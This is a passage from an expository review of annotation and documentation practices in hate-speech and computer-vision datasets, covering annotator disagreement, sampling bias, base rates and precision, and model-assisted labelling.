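A little context thus lowered, by about ten percentage points, the share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone. The choice of question made a larger difference. Workers who saw only the tweet said yes about 16 points more often when asked about anyone than when asked about themselves. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment doesn't show which answers are right, but its results are a good reason for later users to ask for the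 exact question and for whatever the annotators saw beside the tweet.

### Asking for an opinion or a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset makers should choose between two approaches, which they call "descriptive" and "prescriptive". In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, which makes the dataset a kind of survey. In the prescriptive approach, they apply a fixed rule whether or not they agree with it. A social scientist who studies how opinions on hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

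To compare the two, the researchers gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 crowdworkers in Britain. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, this corrects for chance agreement, but it allows for more than two annotators.

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
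| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group, disagreed as much as those who gave their own opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which posts the two groups disagreed on. Most hate-speech papers include a definition, but this result suggests that readers can't tell from a definition alone whether the annotators applied a common rule.

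The contrast would probably be smaller on ordinary tweets, because Röttger and colleagues chose tweets from the Davidson dataset on which the original annotators had split two to one.

Readers need to know whether annotators were asked for their own views or told to follow a rule, because the same figures mean different things in each case. A kappa of 0.20 is a finding about public opinion if annotators gave their own views, but a sign of bad instructions or careless work if they were supposed to follow a rule. When the labels are opinions, a model's output that contradicts the majority label may still match the minority's.

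Röttger and colleagues also classified 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse by what their makers had published. Four leaned towards collecting annotators' own views and five towards applying a fixed rule. The other two, the Davidson dataset and one that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, fitted neither description, and both are among the most used in the field. Waseem and Hovy gave annotators 11 criteria, but one was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves which hashtags were problematic. Three of the four datasets that leaned towards annotators' own views did not state that aim explicitly. Röttger and colleagues could infer it only because the makers had published the questions they put to annotators.

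Both approaches are hard to carry out well. Measuring opinion on a single post fairly may take dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the right population, but most datasets have three to five. No set of rules covers every post, so annotators who follow one still have to use their own judgement on some posts.

### Annotators' beliefs and backgrounds

How much annotators' own judgements differ depends on what they are judging. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how closely some of these beliefs were related to how racist participants rated the five anti-Black posts, on average.

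| Annotator's belief or leaning | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free from restriction | −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal politics | −0.44 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 |

These are large relationships for a survey of this kind. A correlation of −0.57 means scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Race had a smaller effect. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

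For posts in African American English, participants' racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating the posts as racist, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to remove the dialect effect found in the 2019 study.

In a second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The main relationships for anti-Black posts were in the same direction but appeared weaker, with a coefficient of −0.19 for racist beliefs and ratings of racism. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the second study used a different statistical model and measured each belief with a single question. Both studies asked for people's own perceptions. Detailed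 rules might have narrowed the differences, but neither study tested this.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) describes and analyses a much larger source of evidence, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Its public version has 135,556 labels that 8,472 Mechanical Turk workers gave to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The corpus also records which groups each post attacks and eight characteristics of the annotators, including race, income and political ideology.

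For each characteristic, Giorgi and colleagues compared the labels of annotators who had it with those of other annotators on the same posts. They found widespread differences of very uneven strength, and they measured them in two ways. "Prevalence" is the share of comparisons in which the two groups' labels differ. "Intensity" indicates how one-sided those differences are:

intensity = (harsher labels − milder labels) / (harsher labels + milder labels)

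Suppose two groups differ on 10 posts out of 100, and the first group gives the harsher label on nine of the ten. The intensity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1, but the prevalence is only 0.1. A bias with high intensity can therefore affect few labels.

The researchers also told several language models to answer as people with given characteristics, and the models' biases differed from those of the real annotators. These were small open models that are now well out of date, but the result is a reason to be wary of using simulated annotators to reconstruct what a dataset's makers did not record.

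A more recent analysis of the corpus found only a small average difference by race. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) related the hate-speech scores in 44,813 records for comments aimed at people of colour to the comments' meaning and the annotators' race. White annotators' scores were slightly higher, with a coefficient of 0.028. The study standardised both the race variable and the scores, so the gap between the groups is larger than the coefficient, at about 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations if white annotators supplied between 50% and 80% of the records. The gap is still very small, and it is in the opposite direction to the difference in offensiveness ratings among the 641 participants.

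The language associated with high scores also differed somewhat between white and non-white annotators. This difference explained 1.9% of the variation that remained after the researchers accounted for what the groups shared. White annotators seemed to respond more to openly violent words, and non-white annotators more to remarks that depend on context, but these themes changed when the researchers used a different program to represent the words.

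The study's estimates could be too high or too low because it treats all records as independent, although the same people and comments appear repeatedly, and reduces race to white and non-white. The corpus's makers designed its hate-speech score to cancel out differences in how strict individual annotators are, so the differences in the raw labels may be larger than these figures.

Together, the studies suggest that dataset makers often report the less informative details. They disclose age and gender most often, while political leaning, which was clearly related to ratings of anti-Black posts, is very rarely available.

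### How dataset makers find hateful posts

Most posts on any large platform are harmless, so few dataset makers rely on a purely random sample. They use several methods, often in combination:

- **Keyword search.** They collect posts that contain chosen words, which may be insults or topics that tend to attract abuse.
- **Sampling by user or page.** They collect posts from particular accounts or pages, such as those of people whom a site has blocked for personal attacks.
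- **Random sampling.** Every post in a given period has the same chance of selection. Some makers "boost" a random sample by adding posts that are more likely to be abusive.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets by training the same type of model on each. They reduced all the labels to "abusive" and "not abusive" and scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive posts that the model flags). Each model's score is the average of its F1 for the two categories, out of 100.

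| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts | Abusive posts containing a known abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 | 60.3–85.8 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 | 61.3–84.7 |
| Razavi (various) | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 | 60.2–73.3 |
| Warner (various) | By topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 49.3–61.8 |
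| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | By topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 | 53.0–61.7 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | By topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 | 55.7–69.3 |

A dataset with few openly abusive words should be hard to classify, because a model has to detect sarcasm and stereotypes. When models are trained and tested on the same dataset, their scores mostly follow this pattern, but the score on Waseem and Hovy's dataset is surprisingly high. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to the topics of its tweets and who wrote them.

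Waseem and Hovy's search returned many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. As a result, the words most strongly associated with abuse in their dataset include "commentator", "football" and "announcer", whereas in the Founta dataset they are mostly swearwords and slurs. When Wiegand and colleagues ran a model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the model's score on it from 80.5 to 74.7.

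The tweets came from an even narrower group. Two accounts posted more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account posted 99% of the racist ones, so a model can do well on such data by learning how three people write.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, measured the consequences with two published models that had F1 scores above 90 on this dataset. They first corrected errors that had let information from the test tweets leak into training, which brought both scores below 80. When they then tested the models only on users whose tweets had not appeared in training, the average score fell below 44. Part of this last drop may come from having fewer hateful tweets to train on, but that shortage also results from the sampling, because the most prolific authors wrote most of the dataset's hateful tweets.

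Arango and colleagues then built a less skewed dataset (*You Are What You Tweet*, 2020). They added the hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, allowed at most 250 tweets per user in each category, and put all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Models did better on other data when the mix of users in their training data was controlled more carefully.

Datasets differ in more than their sampling, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate sampling's effect. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied two sampling methods to the same pools of posts. They took two large datasets, one of Wikipedia discussions and one of comments from the platform Civil Comments, and drew sets of 20,000 posts from each, either at random or by searching for topics such as immigration and feminism.

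| Pool | F1 for abusive posts, random selection | F1 for abusive posts, topic search |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic searches made abuse harder to detect in both pools, but the difference between the pools was much larger. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. But the two pools had different labelling schemes, so "source" here includes the labelling as well as the website. The study tested fairly broad topics in pools that others had already assembled, so its result is compatible with the finding that a few football tweets and prolific authors distorted one particular dataset.

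### The share of hateful posts and false alarms

Even without odd topics or dominant authors, a dataset with an unusually large share of hateful posts will give a misleading idea of how often a model's warnings are right. Take an imaginary classifier with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. A research group runs it on two sets of 10,000 posts:

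| | 30% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 3,000 | 100 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 2,400 | 80 |
| Harmless posts | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 350 | 495 |
| Precision | 2,400 / 2,750 ≈ 87% | 80 / 575 ≈ 14% |

The classifier recognises each kind of post equally well in both sets, but about six out of seven of its warnings in the second set are false. It would need a false-positive rate of about 0.12% to keep a precision of 87% there. In practice, the false-positive rate would rarely stay the same between the two sets. It might be lower on random posts, because harmless posts from a keyword search often contain words that confuse a model, or it might be higher, as the football test shows.

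The share of hateful posts on real platforms is well below 30%. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise figure for hate speech alone. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, with three labels per tweet. Averaged over eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time. At that share, the imaginary classifier's precision would be about 4%.

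Real classifiers had similar trouble. Tonneau and colleagues found no setting in any of the eight languages at which a model caught most hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught many hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Newer, stronger models may do better. Many of the tweets that the specialised models rated most likely to be hateful were rude but did not attack a protected group, and others only quoted or mentioned hate.

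The models were still good at ranking tweets. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores contained about half of all hateful tweets, although only about one in 20 of these high-scoring tweets was hateful. This ranking is useful for deciding which tweets human moderators should read first, but not for deleting tweets automatically. A benchmark in which a third of the posts are hateful would make automatic deletion look much safer than it is.

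### The cost of random samples

The usual defence of keyword searches is that random samples contain too little hate to label affordably, and the Twitter study's figures support this. Its basic random sample had 30,000 tweets per language. If 0.29% of them were hateful, that is fewer than 90 hateful tweets in each language. Finding 1,000 would mean labelling about 345,000 tweets, which takes over a million labels with three annotators per tweet.

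In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) report paying about $5,000 in total for three annotators to label each of 9,667 tweets. At that rate, labelling 345,000 tweets would cost nearly $180,000. Their annotators also had to mark the words that justified their answers, so yes-or-no labels alone would cost less, but still too much for most research groups.

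Rahman and colleagues propose a compromise from the study of search engines, where researchers have long had to find the few relevant documents in a huge collection. The method, called pooling, has four steps:

1. Collect a large random sample of tweets without any keywords.
2. Train several types of model on several existing hate-speech datasets. The researchers used five of each.
3. Have every model score every tweet, and keep each tweet that at least one model scores above a threshold.
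4. Draw tweets at random from those that remain, and give them to annotators.

A lower threshold brings in more varied tweets but fewer hateful ones. Annotators labelled 14.1% of the final set of 4,999 tweets as hateful, roughly 50 times the share in the 2026 Twitter study, though under a different definition. The dataset scored 14.6% on the researchers' measure of how much of the range of hate a dataset covers, compared with 10.4% for the best earlier dataset. Only seven of the 9,534 users in the full collection had more than two tweets, so no small group of users dominated it. Existing models did far worse on the new dataset than on the datasets they were trained on.

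The wider coverage may come partly from a broader definition of hate speech. The researchers' examples of hate that keywords miss are insults to Republicans and liberals, which many definitions would exclude. Pooling also depends on older datasets, so it will miss any form of hate that none of the 25 models detects.

Another method, active learning, needs no older datasets. A model trained on a few examples picks the tweets it predicts are most likely to be hateful, annotators label them, and the model trains again on the larger set. In a simulation on the finished dataset, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets at half the labelling cost. The first few examples can still affect which tweets the model picks.

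Neither method preserves the natural share of hateful posts, so precision measured on the resulting data will still be too high. A group could train its model on such a dataset and label a separate random sample to estimate precision. That sample would have to be fairly large, but it would not need to contain enough hateful posts to train the model.

### Which effects other researchers could check

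Wiegand and colleagues found the large effects of topics and authors without any information about annotators. They needed only the tweets and their labels to find the football problem. To find the author problem, they also needed to know which tweets came from the same account, which they could trace using the tweet identification numbers that Waseem and Hovy had published. Wiegand and colleagues praise the dataset's careful documentation and say that they could not have investigated it otherwise. The best-known example of biased sampling therefore comes from a comparatively open dataset, and other datasets may have similar faults that nobody can see.

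Arango and colleagues asked two other teams to help identify tweets by the same user. The Davidson team did, but the organisers of a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women declined, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should concern language rather than users. Privacy is a serious reason to withhold names, but researchers can count tweets per author without them. Tonneau and colleagues, for instance, replaced the account identifiers in their 2026 data with codes.

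The effects of annotators' backgrounds are harder to study after the fact. The analyses of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, including the finding that race made little difference on average, were possible only because its makers had recorded who the annotators were. The corpus has no questionnaires on racist beliefs or free speech. To study those attitudes in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues had to recruit and question new annotators.

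Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages and found that those in English systematically lack information on where the posts and annotators come from. They could infer the writer's country for only 8% of the English posts, and most of these writers were in the United States or Britain. An abbreviation for "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan is a racist slur in Britain, so the right label for a tweet that contains it may depend on where the writer lives.

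## Does putting efficiency before care explain the omissions?

A preference for speed and low cost probably explains some of the omissions, but there is much less evidence for this than for the omissions themselves. The explanation comes from *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, which argues that makers of vision datasets put efficiency before care. Its examples show that many makers wanted quick, cheap labels, but not that this is why they left details out of their papers. The makers of at least one recent dataset emphasise low cost but still give an unusually full account of the people who labelled it.

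### The argument and its evidence

Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna reason in three steps:

1. Makers of vision datasets present speed and low cost as merits.
2. They write little about pay, consent or how they reached their decisions.
3. What they value therefore shapes both how they make a dataset and what they write about it.

For the first step, the researchers quote the datasets' own descriptions. Families in the Wild, a collection of family photographs, reports organising and labelling 11,193 pictures "with minimal manual labor". Stanford Region Labeling advertises a total cost of under $250. SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes, describes the cost of labelling as a problem that was slowing down new collections on the scale of ImageNet. Other projects, such as ScanNet, put a lot of work into software that let large numbers of untrained people do the labelling.

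The second step rests mainly on counts, such as the finding that four of 63 publications state whether annotators were paid. The researchers add cases in which dataset makers treated people's wishes as an obstacle. The makers of M3, a dataset for identifying people by their physical traits, reported that fingerprints were hard to collect because some recruits had second thoughts about privacy. Another team found that privacy concerns made photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery very hard to obtain, so it took pictures from the web instead.

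The researchers' third step is to suggest a cause. They suggest that many authors may have recorded little beyond basic technical facts because they put efficiency first. They also hold conferences, journals and university departments partly responsible, which decide what kind of paper gets published.

### What care means

The researchers define care as slow and thoughtful decisions, more ethical ways of collecting data and treating annotators, and fairer pay. They also count reporting pay as care. This makes their argument partly circular, because a lack of care cannot explain leaving out pay if leaving it out already counts as a lack of care.

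They recommend that dataset makers do four things:

- ask copyright holders, or the people in the pictures, for permission
- compensate both the people who supply data and those who label it, in a form that suits them
- submit the project to an ethics review and report how others are likely to use the data
- store the data where someone controls access, under clear terms of use.

Nearly all of this concerns how to make a dataset rather than how to document it. The study's advice to describe annotators' backgrounds and publish detailed documentation comes instead in its discussions of positionality (how people's backgrounds shape what they see) and the low standing of data work. The researchers' own remedies therefore link missing documentation to efficiency less closely than the third step suggests.

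Their main example of care is CAFE, a set of photographs of children showing emotions. They praise its makers for obtaining parents' consent and an ethics review, although this was slower than taking pictures from the web. *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set* (LoBue and Thrasher, 2015) describes a laborious procedure. A photographer trained to recognise facial muscle movements worked with 154 children aged two to eight, showing them each expression and prompting them to correct their attempts. A hundred students then judged all 1,192 photographs twice, a week apart, in sessions of about an hour and a half.

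Because LoBue and Thrasher had recorded the students' gender and race or ethnicity, they could check whether accuracy differed between groups. Women named the intended expression 68% of the time and men 63%, and accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity.

But CAFE's makers also saved time where they could. The children were already visiting the laboratory for another study, and the students were untrained, which the makers wanted because most studies that use such photographs show them to similar participants. The paper is also a work of psychology, where authors routinely describe their participants and name the board that approved the study. Its fuller reporting may therefore come as much from that field's habits as from its makers' values.

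Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna suggest that CAFE's makers could have shown even more care by compensating the children and the annotators. The CAFE paper does not mention whether either group was compensated, so unless the three researchers had another source, they assumed from the omission that neither was.

### The comparison with archives

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, had earlier drawn a similar contrast by placing data collection methods on a scale. At the "laissez-faire" end, people gather whatever is easily available, for instance by downloading photographs in bulk. At the "interventionist" end, trained staff judge each addition against a written purpose. Jo and Gebru associate computer vision and language processing with the laissez-faire end because these fields emphasise size and efficiency, though they add that no point on the scale is best for every project.

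To show how the interventionist approach works, they describe the procedure at the Hoover archives in California:

1. A mission statement sets the topics that the archive covers.
2. A collection policy specifies what staff should look for, where to look and what to leave out.
3. Archivists appraise each group of documents for its relevance, rarity, authenticity and likely value to later generations.
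4. Staff index the documents and discard any that are irrelevant or too private.

Committees make the decisions in the first two stages, and professional staff make them in the last two. Archivists keep records of these decisions because they expect people to use the collection long after the archivists themselves have gone. For the fictional forum dataset, the equivalent would be a note on why the group chose its 25 search words and rejected others.

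The procedure suggests one way that careful work produces documentation. When several people make decisions in turn, each needs to know what the others decided, so they write it down. A researcher who downloads a dataset alone in an afternoon has no such need. Jo and Gebru give the example of WebText, the text OpenAI used to train its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected eight million documents by following links from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links in posts with at least three more upvotes than downvotes. It did not report whether it had chosen particular parts of Reddit, or the days and times it collected the links.

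The comparison is weak evidence about motives. Jo and Gebru infer that OpenAI chose this method partly because it was cheap and quick, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason. They describe the procedures that archives follow but do not measure how complete the resulting records are. Archives also exist to preserve material for later users, and they have permanent staff, who may lose their professional membership if they break the rules. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that similar methods would be expensive for much larger datasets and that selective collecting gives archivists a lot of power over what survives.

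### What silence can show

*Do Datasets Have Politics?* treats what dataset authors leave out as a signal of what they value. This is weak evidence about any single paper, because a detail can be missing for many other reasons. The study's three researchers worked only from documents and interviewed none of the dataset makers.

They anticipate part of this objection. They concede that vision researchers might describe their own values differently, but consider openly stating their own standpoint a strength of the study. Outsiders can notice habits that insiders take for granted. Stating a standpoint tells readers where an interpretation comes from, but it does not test whether the interpretation is right.

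An omission shared by many papers is better evidence than an omission in one, but it shows what the field required rather than what individual authors cared about. If almost no publications mention pay, reviewers and editors must have been willing to accept papers without it.

Interviews offer more direct evidence of motives. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) draws on interviews with people who make datasets, and reports that incentives in machine learning do not match what it takes to make them fairly. One participant could not remember ever seeing explicit guidelines for collecting a fair dataset. Someone who makes a dataset quickly and cheaply may therefore have preferred to work more slowly, or may not have known what slower work should involve.

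The first step of the argument also needs qualifying, because saving money on each label can pay for more checking. ImageNet's makers used cheap crowdwork to collect at least ten votes on many of their images, and an organiser of PASCAL VOC checked every annotation. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna acknowledge that some makers spent time and money on quality control. These makers cared about the accuracy of the labels, whether or not they cared about the people who assigned them, and the word "care" makes the two easy to confuse.

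The long descriptions of equipment in the CMU Multi-PIE and KAIST papers are harder to reconcile with the argument. If authors had simply wanted to save effort in writing, they would have shortened these passages too, instead of being selective about what they reported.

As a defender of the argument could point out, selective reporting is evidence of priorities, since these authors described lenses but not annotators. But authors who describe 15 cameras are not putting efficiency first. They more likely regard equipment as part of the science and labelling as a preliminary chore. The three researchers themselves suggest that authors describe hardware so that others can repeat the work or compare set-ups.

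If efficiency were the cause, papers that discuss the cost of labelling should disclose less than other papers. The study does not test this, but its lists of examples allow a very rough check. ModaNet, a dataset of fashion photographs, is one of the eleven datasets whose makers discussed the cost or time of labelling, and one of only five with demographic details about the annotators. One in eleven (9%) is about the same as the overall rate of five in 63 (8%). These numbers are far too small to settle the question, but they show no sign that makers who discuss cost disclose less. A proper test would use the study's published data to compare the two groups on every detail, allowing for year and type of publication.

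### Less to report, or less willingness to report it

Putting efficiency before care could explain a missing detail in two ways. A group that trains nobody, holds no meetings and collects one label per item has no training session, adjudication rule or agreement figure to report. Or a group may have trained its annotators, settled their disagreements and measured agreement, but decided that writing this up was not worth the time.

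*LLM-jp* (2024) describes a project to build Japanese language models, whose team used a quick method to label a dataset for detecting toxic text. Only one person labelled each text "due to budget constraints", so the team could not calculate agreement between annotators. The team explained this in a footnote and added that the annotators had discussed the criteria at length before and during the work. The budget limited what the team could report, but they needed only a sentence or two to explain the gap.

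In other cases, authors seem to have done the work but left it out of the main paper, as with COCO's labelling instructions and possibly ImageNet's quiz for workers. It is unclear in both cases whether they were saving time, short of space or unaware that anyone would want the information.

Neither explanation fits pay well. Every group that hired crowdworkers had a payment to report, even if its method was quick. Reporting the price per task would have taken one short sentence, such as "we paid ten cents per task," and no calculation. An hourly rate takes more effort because someone has to time the work. If authors left things out mainly to save time, short and simple facts should be among the best reported. Pay is among the worst reported, so authors probably thought it irrelevant or preferred not to publish it.

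### Datasets labelled partly by models

People did almost all the labelling that the 2021 study discusses. In some datasets from 2025 and 2026, models assign most of the labels and people check some of them. The makers of these newer datasets often present the savings as a main result, so efficiency matters to them at least as much as it did to earlier makers. If valuing efficiency led authors to write little about labelling, the papers on these datasets should contain especially little detail about it. Two examples, one from each field, do not fit that prediction.

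The vision example is *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Meta built the SA-Co dataset to train and test SAM 3. One model proposes phrases for each image, and another draws the outlines. A verifier then judges whether the outlines are good and whether any object is missing. People correct the cases with missing objects.

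At first, people did all the verifying. Meta then used their decisions to train language models to verify outlines, which roughly doubled the speed of the whole process. The human role differs between parts of the dataset:

| Part of SA-Co | What people did |
|---|---|
| Main image training set, first round (4.3 million image–phrase pairs) | Verified the outlines and corrected failures |
| Main image training set, later rounds (about 142 million pairs) | Concentrated on the hardest cases, while models did a growing share of the verifying |
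| Synthetic training set (39.4 million images) | Nothing |
| "Gold" test set | Three people labelled each pair |
| "Silver" test set | One person labelled each pair |

Three people labelled each pair in the Gold set, so Carion and colleagues could estimate how well people do the task. People scored 72.8 out of 100 on the main measure for outlines, and SAM 3 scored 54.1. The Silver set has only one label per pair, so it does not allow this comparison.

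The team also tested labels made without people by leaving pictures of food and drink out of the training data, then adding them back with different kinds of labels. Models trained on fully automatic labels did slightly worse at first than models trained on labels that people had helped to make, but they caught up as the amount of data grew. For the last stage of training SAM 3's object detector, the team nevertheless dropped the synthetic set and used only the best data it had.

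Here, a concern with efficiency led to a longer description of the labelling, probably because the labelling process was one of the paper's technical contributions. The CMU Multi-PIE team may have described its cameras for the same reason.

The hate-speech example is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), a study of hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model first filtered 277,902 comments down to 25,974 that seemed to concern immigration. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then labelled all of these for $28. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them for $416, including the platform's fee.

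Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on human labels for three of the four base language models. The GPT-5.2 set had about 6.5 times as many labels and still cost only about a tenth as much. But the classifiers trained on it were more often very confident when they were wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to catch in systems that send only uncertain cases to people.

Although low cost is one of their main findings, Hakimi and colleagues report a great deal about the human work:

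- **Recruitment.** They hired eight proficient German speakers through the platform Prolific and kept six after a qualification test.
- **Instructions.** A pilot with a single general question produced a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175. They replaced it with two questions, whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The model received the same guidelines, word for word.
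- **Agreement.** Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the second pilot and 0.43 for the comments in the main round that three people labelled. The other 3,800 comments had one annotator each.
- **Expert check.** An expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3%.
- **Backgrounds.** The six were mostly white and all lived in Germany. The team had not screened them for political views.
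- **Pay.** Each received £9 an hour for 20 minutes of testing, an hour of pilot work and three hours in the main round.

Readers can check the wage, which they could not do with Stanford Region Labeling's $250. Paying six people £9 an hour for four hours and 20 minutes comes to £234, which matches the published breakdown. If the six shared the main round equally, each labelled about 1,100 comments in three paid hours, or about one every ten seconds. If the payment was fixed, anyone who took longer earned less than £9 an hour. The labelling was not slow, but readers have enough information to judge whether it was careful enough.

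The paper also discloses weaknesses in the human checks. To check whether the first filter had discarded relevant comments, the team had GPT-5.2 review 500 of the rejected ones. It found none about immigration, but the authors acknowledge that a human check would have been stronger. The team had also used labels from another version of the GPT-5.2 prompt to choose which comments the crowdworkers would see, so the human test set is not independent of the model. The crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile under the two-question version.

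These two papers show that authors can prize efficiency and still describe the human work in detail. But two papers are too few to show what is typical, and both may be better documented than most.

When a model helps label a dataset, the makers also need to report how they chose which items people would check. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) studies discussions on the software platform GitHub. A language model labels each discussion, a second program predicts which labels are probably wrong, and people review only the ones it flags. Nobody reviews the mistakes that the second program misses. To judge such a dataset, readers need to know how many items people reviewed and how often the labels were wrong in a random sample of the rest.

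Checking a sample of labels can be fairly cheap. *ToxiFrench* (2025) labelled about 90% of its French comments automatically and the rest by hand, and tested both methods on 500 comments, half of them toxic. The automatic rule matched the human labels almost perfectly. A second annotator, paid €15 an hour, agreed with the first on 90% of the sample. The first had marked nearly 10% of the comments as "maybe".

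*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) went further. Its dataset records which claims in hateful and other messages are worth fact-checking, and three experts labelled all of it separately from the model-assisted process. The two methods produced similar proportions of each label. The experts disagreed on 73 claims, which a fourth person then reviewed. The model-assisted process had also sent 53 of these to a person for a decision, but not the other 20.

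## What other reasons do authors have for leaving these choices out?

Saving time and money is only one possible reason for leaving out how a dataset was made. Describing data earns authors little credit, and they may think it doesn't matter who the annotators were. If an outside company did the labelling, the authors may never have known the details. Sometimes nobody has kept the records, or the details are confidential. The evidence for these explanations comes from interviews and fieldwork, and is more direct than the evidence for the efficiency argument. But the studies describe how people make datasets, and none of them asked authors why a particular paper omits a particular detail, so it takes some inference to explain the gaps in published papers.

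### Credit for data work

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and preventing poaching. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. They said models bring prestige, because papers on new models attract citations and help their authors get jobs, while improvements to data are harder to track and bring few rewards. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling.

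Poor documentation between organisations had caused trouble later in a project for 11 of the 53 participants. One roboticist described losing four months' worth of medical data because background details were missing and collaborators had changed the data's format without understanding the context. By contrast, a team working in a Nordic ocean was able to save a large part of its dataset because its notes included the time of a lunch break. People who neglect notes that they will need themselves are unlikely to write better ones for other people.

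Some authors may also leave these choices out because they were not taught which details readers need. Participants said that university courses used clean, ready-made datasets and did not teach students how to document a dataset, train annotators or design a labelling task.

Most of these participants were building working systems, and only nine were at universities. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) reports interviews with people more like those who write dataset papers. The 18 interviewees had made influential datasets, including UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions, and C4, a huge collection of web text. Most had worked in very small teams, and some had faced conference deadlines or feared that rivals were building something similar. One of the nine people behind T5, the Google language model for which C4 was made, said that none of them was "the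 dataset person".

Zamir, who worked on UCF101, gave a different reason for not reporting these choices. He said papers that are open about their limitations get rejected more often, because reviewers simply copy the limitations into their reviews. If he is right, full reporting is risky as well as unrewarded. An author who reports low agreement, as Hakimi and colleagues did, gives reviewers an objection they might not otherwise have thought of. But this is one researcher's impression, and Orr and Crawford did not compare it with actual reviews.

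Publication can discourage questions about a dataset. A maker of TweetEval, a set of tests for classifying tweets, said the team had not checked most of its source datasets for bias because they were already published.

### Choices that seem not to matter

Authors have little reason to describe their annotators if they believe any competent person would have given the same labels. On this view, disagreement is error, and a majority vote removes most of it. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna infer a similar attitude from vision papers, arguing that dataset creators value impartiality over positionality.

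Leaving out details about the annotators makes sense only if other annotators would have chosen the same labels. Even if these authors treat annotators as measuring instruments, that would not explain the omission, since vision researchers often describe their cameras carefully, presumably because other cameras would have taken different pictures.

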